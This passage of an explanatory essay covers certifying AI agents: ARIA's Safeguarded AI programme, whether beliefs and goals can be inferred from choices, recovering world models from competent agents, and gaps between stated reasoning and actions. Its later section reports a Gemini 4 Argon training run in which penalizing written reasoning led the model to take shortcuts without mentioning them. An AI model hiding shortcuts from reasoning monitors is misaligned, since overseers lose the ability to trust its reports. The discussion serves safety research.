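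ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the pace of AI, not any failure to build sound models. But the change moves the work to the area where the model claim is easiest to establish. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert hackers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems later. According to the new thesis, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

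The funded projects have so far produced groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theory projects, which together aim to define languages for writing sound overapproximations of many kinds of system. The most concretely described application is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where the SAILS project team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA reports no safety guarantee for a working supply chain.

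Eight cybersecurity projects share a further £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call asks for computer-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers, and a separate team of hackers will then try to break each system. If the proofs are correct, any successful attack will expose a false assumption or a gap in the specification. ARIA has announced the aims of these projects but no results, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

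## Agents whose beliefs and decisions are not separate parts

The verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system has its own world model, so nobody needs to find one inside the agent. An auditor who wants to check what the agent itself believes does have to look inside the agent. This was easy for the robot in the office building, because its state estimator and policy were separate programs and an engineer could print out the belief state. It is harder for a language model that runs commands on a server, because one network does both jobs. The network extends a transcript piece by piece, acting as a policy when it writes a command and as a world model when it predicts what the command will return.

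*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators and video generators, but also to models that jointly predict future observations and actions. In a joint model, claims about the agent's beliefs and claims about its decisions concern the same object, and any retraining can change both the beliefs and the decisions. An auditor can still try to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, or ask the agent to state them.

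### Choices fix only a product

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state of the world, each multiplied by the probability of that state. The probabilities are unique if the utility of an outcome never depends on the state in which it occurs. Without this assumption, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined in 1990, the agent's choices determine only the product of probability and utility.

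For example, two delivery robots have to choose a speed before they know whether the road is icy:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| First robot: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First robot: utility of driving fast | 10 | −2 |
| First robot: utility of driving slowly | 4 | 2 |
| Second robot: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second robot: utility of driving fast | 6.25 | −5 |
| Second robot: utility of driving slowly | 2.5 | 5 |

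The second robot's utilities are the first robot's multiplied by 0.625 on a dry road and by 2.5 on an icy one. Both robots calculate an expected utility of 4 for driving fast and 3 for driving slowly. They agree about every other option too, because multiplying the second robot's probabilities of 0.8 for dry and 0.2 for icy by these factors gives 0.5 in each case, which is the first robot's probability for each state. They will still make the same choices after a thermometer reading if they agree on how likely that reading is in each state, since it changes the product of probability and utility by the same factors for both robots.

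Suppose the road is icy half the time and the first robot's utilities are the ones the owner wants. The second robot then has a false belief, but a compensating error in its utilities makes it choose perfectly. If a developer corrects its probabilities to 0.5 each and leaves the utilities alone, driving fast scores 0.6 and driving slowly scores 3.75, so the robot slows down when it shouldn't. Separate replacement fails here because correcting the belief makes the robot's choices worse, even though no test of its choices before the correction could have revealed a fault.

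Some decision theorists don't regard this as a problem, because they see the probabilities as only a convenient part of a formula that predicts choices. But *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Someone who only wants to predict the sealed robot can take the first view, but a developer who intends to replace one of its parts can't.

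In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) proposes a way to infer beliefs from bets even when the value of money depends on the outcome. In the main example, a man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering. Her bets on his recovery wouldn't reveal this figure, because money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. But suppose he joins a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he got, so bets on the treatment that are conditional on his health do reveal her beliefs.

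For example, she might put the probability of the placebo at 25 percent if he recovers and 56.25 percent if he doesn't. The weighted average of these must be 50 percent, so her overall probability of recovery during the trial is 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2/0.5, or 10 percent, which is the figure she started with.

The method works if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has no stake in the side question. Tsakas acknowledges that nobody can test the second condition from choices alone. That condition is easier to defend than Savage's assumption, because the experimenter picks the side question after seeing what the agent's preferences depend on. But nobody has a reliable list of what a trained network's preferences depend on.

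### Absurd goals that fit the behaviour

Inferring an agent's goals is no easier. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state. Even this observer can't work out the reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's policy. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

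The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. For a robot that delivers parcels but tends to arrive late, the shortest explanations include these:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy regardless.
- It wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and always does what it wants.
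- It hates exactly those actions, and always does what it hates most.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, which every correct explanation has to imply anyway. A sensible explanation also has to specify the robot's bias. One such explanation is that the robot wants parcels to arrive on time but underestimates how slow the lift is. The opposite explanation, that the robot wants the parcels to be late and its planner works against its goals, is about equally short.

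These results depend on using a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the shortest in such a language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, even with their own earlier judgements. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality that can't come from observation alone.

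A policy claim can avoid this difficulty by leaving goals out. The braking car's certificate concerned when the car brakes, so it would be equally valid whatever the car's goals were.

### Reading a world model out of a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover an accurate world model from its policy alone.

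The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training. It requires the environment to be finite and fully observed by the agent, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and every state reachable from every other.

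Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the command "east" works for the robot in the row of squares, and the robot can now see which square it is in. The true figure is 90 percent. The auditor sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

- Beep first, then succeed in at most k of the next 100 attempts to move east from a given square.
- Flash a lamp first, then succeed in more than k of those 100 attempts.

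The robot can take as long as it likes to return to the square between attempts. Its first action shows which of the two it is pursuing. The chance of at most 89 successes is 42 percent, and the chance of at most 90 is 55 percent. The best policy is therefore to flash the lamp for every k up to 89 and beep from 90 onwards. The auditor raises k until the robot switches at 90, then subtracts one half to get an estimate of 89.5 percent. A robot with a δ of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at either 89 or 90 would lower its chance of meeting the goal by more than a tenth of the best possible chance.

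Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error of its estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 3.2 percentage points. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the bound rises only to 4.2 points.

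By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results can't reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. This is because all the actions might have the same effects, which would make every choice optimal whatever the probabilities are.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10, 0.034 for depth 50 and 0.031 for depth 200. The error hardly fell beyond depth 50, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of the agents, but the procedure still worked well on average.

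These agents planned with an explicit learned model, although the procedure had no access to it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether a large network without an explicit model could be queried in the same way.

### Agents that randomize or can't see

The original theorem covers only agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

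An agent that flips a coin to decide between beeping and flashing has at least half the best possible chance of achieving each such goal, even if it knows nothing about the environment. For agents that may act at random, Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and the estimates are less accurate. With 100 attempts, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 3.2 to 5.4 percentage points.

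Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The auditor can ask a robot that always makes the best choice to pick between r successful moves in a row and a single failed move. If p is 90 percent, the chance of a failure is 10 percent, while the chance of 21 successes in a row is 10.9 percent and of 22 is 9.8 percent. The robot therefore switches to the failure at r = 22, and the auditor can tell from this switch alone that p is between 89.7 and 90.1 percent.

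The result for agents that can't see everything holds even for a robot whose camera is covered, because the goals refer to the real state, and the robot can achieve them without knowing that it has. If there is no time limit, wandering at random works as well as any other way of collecting the 100 attempts. Only the first decision matters, and the robot needs to know p to make it well. But if the goals referred to what the camera shows, and it always showed black, every policy would do equally well and we could learn nothing from the robot's choices. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

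### Why the results are compatible

The positive theorems don't contradict the negative ones, because the observer starts with different information. In Savage's setting, the observer has to infer beliefs and utilities together, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's, goals and planning. Richens and colleagues give the observer the goal and assume that the agent is good at achieving it. They score the agent by its probability of success, so a success on ice counts the same as one on a dry road.

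The recovered model also describes the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If the second delivery robot pursued suitable goals with its distorted weights, it would choose exactly as the first robot does, so the procedure would return the true 50 percent for ice, not the 20 percent stored inside the robot. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure can recover the agent's own beliefs if one instead assumes that it acts nearly optimally according to those beliefs. This means assuming from the start that the agent has a world model.

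The competence assumption is the weak point for certification. It compares the agent with the best possible agent, and an auditor can't calculate the best agent's success rate without knowing the transition probabilities. If a robot achieves a goal 40 percent of the time, δ is 0 if the best possible rate is 40 percent, and 0.5 if it is 80 percent. An auditor who knew enough to establish δ would often not need the recovered model.

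The error bound is also loose for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 the bound is about 0.1 percent, ten times the probability itself. The bound would shrink to the size of the probability only if the agent were competent at goals with about 22,000 subgoals. The theorem further assumes that the agent can return to every state. A crash that destroys the car or a command that deletes the only copy of a file violates this assumption, and these are the events that safety specifications usually forbid.

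The agent also needs competence only at the goals used in the queries. A robot that delivers parcels competently but has never had a goal involving the corridor lamp may have no information about the lamp. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses its implicit model to plan. The model also doesn't have to show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, so a recovered model could predict that poor visibility and collisions occur together but not what would happen if visibility alone got worse.

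### Models that predict only value

Some agents do have a separate model that describes little besides value. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Training required the model to predict rewards, the value of each position and the moves that planning would favour, but did not require its internal states to resemble a board or a screen. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for the policies that matter, even if it gets other things wrong.

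Zhu and colleagues used cases like the corridor lamp to show that such a model can be wrong about every next state and still give every policy its exact value. That is enough for maximizing an average reward, but it may not be for a safety specification.

Suppose a robot arm can pick up a vase by the side or by the rim. The side grip has a 90 percent chance of delivering the vase quickly, which is worth 10, and a 10 percent chance of breaking it, which is worth 0. The rim grip is slow but safe and is worth 8. A value-equivalent model could represent the side grip as leading to a single state worth 9. An agent using this model correctly picks the side grip if its only goal is to maximize average value. But if the specification allows at most a 1 percent chance of breaking the vase, an evaluator can't use this model to check the policy, because the model doesn't represent the possibility of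 breakage.

The value of 9 also depends on what the robot does after it picks up the vase. If a new policy carries vases up a staircase and drops a third of them, the old figure is wrong, even though the grip works as before. A model of values therefore has part of a policy built into it, and its certificate is no longer valid when that part changes.

A developer can train the model to predict a second value, the probability that the vase breaks. The model can then support a specification about breakage without describing the vase in detail, but each new specification needs another prediction and another round of testing.

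### A model that contains its own agent

A world model usually takes the agent's action as an input, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will choose. But if the world contains something that depends on the agent's policy, such as other copies of the same agent, the model can't avoid predicting the agent's choices.

Suppose ten identical robots that can't communicate each have to take one of two corridors. A trip takes 1 minute plus 0.1 minutes for every robot in the corridor. If their shared model predicts that one corridor will be empty, all ten take it and the trip takes 2 minutes. The only prediction that stays true when the robots act on it is that each robot picks either corridor with equal probability. To predict the traffic, the model has to predict the policy that uses its predictions.

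In the worst case, an agent consults a prediction of its own action and does the opposite, so any definite prediction is false. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that randomness can resolve the contradiction. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program consults the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

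A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is one half, which the oracle can produce by answering yes half the time.

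Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that an oracle exists that is consistent for all such programs at once. Agents that use it to predict one another and then choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. So a correct model of a world that contains the agent is possible in principle. But no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, so in practice the agent would have to rely on approximations.

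Even with a perfect oracle, the world model couldn't be certified separately from the policy. The prediction of equal traffic in the corridors depends on the robots' policy as well as the building, and it becomes false if a developer gives the robots a preference for turning left. A looser model that allows the other nine robots to go either way avoids this problem. Each trip then takes between 1.1 and 2 minutes whatever policy they run, and someone can check this without knowing the policy. The drawback is a wider range, as it was for the traffic model that allowed any driver to cut in.

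### Stated reasoning and actual choices

Language models can write down their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning doesn't always determine the action. When it doesn't, an auditor can't treat the written reasoning as the agent's beliefs and check it separately.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma 2 model from Google on a game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of several levers with unknown average rewards. The model was told to use a standard rule that gives less-tried levers a larger bonus, and to write out the calculation. Its reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. When the reasoning was correct, the model chose the lever the rule recommended only 21 percent of the time, and the best of the levers it had already tried 58 percent of the time. The model therefore both reasoned correctly and acted on that reasoning in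 only about 18 percent of its decisions.

An auditor who checked only the reasoning would have rated this model well. Further training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its decisions, and Gemma 2 is an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But the result shows that a single network can state correct beliefs and still make poor decisions.

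Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model may not have taken fewer shortcuts. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

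An auditor can find the Gemma problem by comparing the written recommendation with the action that follows it. That comparison doesn't reveal a shortcut the reasoning never mentions, so the auditor has to examine the action itself. Written reasoning is still useful for finding problems, and a developer who doesn't penalize it during training can expect it to reveal more. But before it could support a certificate, someone would have to set an upper limit on how often it leaves out something important, and that limit would hold only for the model and training on which it was measured.

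### The case against any division

One school of cognitive science rejects the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that beliefs and decisions are different things even when one network produces both. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, compare the traditional picture of the mind, in which perception and action are separate modules with thought in between, to the separation principle of control theory. They list five conditions for the principle: linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, known noise levels, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that receives a copy of every command. They doubt that living things meet any of them.

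The last condition matters most in Baltieri and Buckley's argument. In the example of the cart on a track, the filter could cancel the effect of each push because it had a copy of the push's size. Without that copy, a push of −2 cm would make the next estimate wrong by 1 cm on average. Baltieri and Buckley argue that the other conditions can hold approximately, but that the filter either has the copy or doesn't.

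According to a theory called active inference, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and simple reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. The prediction is false when the brain makes it and becomes true because the body acts on it. An auditor who tested such a system's beliefs for accuracy would count every intended movement as an error, at least until the movement was complete.

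The theory's account of the brain is disputed, and so is the claim that a copy can't be partial. When the cart's wheels slipped, a push moved it only 90 percent as far as the filter predicted, so the filter's copy was in effect 10 percent wrong. The estimation error then contained a twentieth of the push, compared with half when there is no copy. The two parts interacted only slightly, and a tolerance could cover that.

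On this criterion, a language-model agent is closer to an engineer's controller than to the brain as active inference describes it, because the agent's transcript records every command it has issued. But the agent has no boundary between the part that uses this record to update beliefs and the part that chooses the next command.

If the world model is external to the agent, such as one used by a verifier or a shield, certification does not require a boundary between the agent's beliefs and its decisions. The only information the policy claim then needs about the agent is its possible actions, which are observable. The objection from cognitive science would apply only to certificates that rely on the agent's own beliefs.

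Someone still has to produce the external model, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from capable agents, particularly in domains that people can't yet model themselves. They see this as an advantage for safety, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. But people usually can't establish the agent's competence independently, so they would have to treat the extracted model like an expert's draft and test it against the real environment. The tests would have to concentrate on rare and irreversible events, where the theorem's guarantee is weakest.
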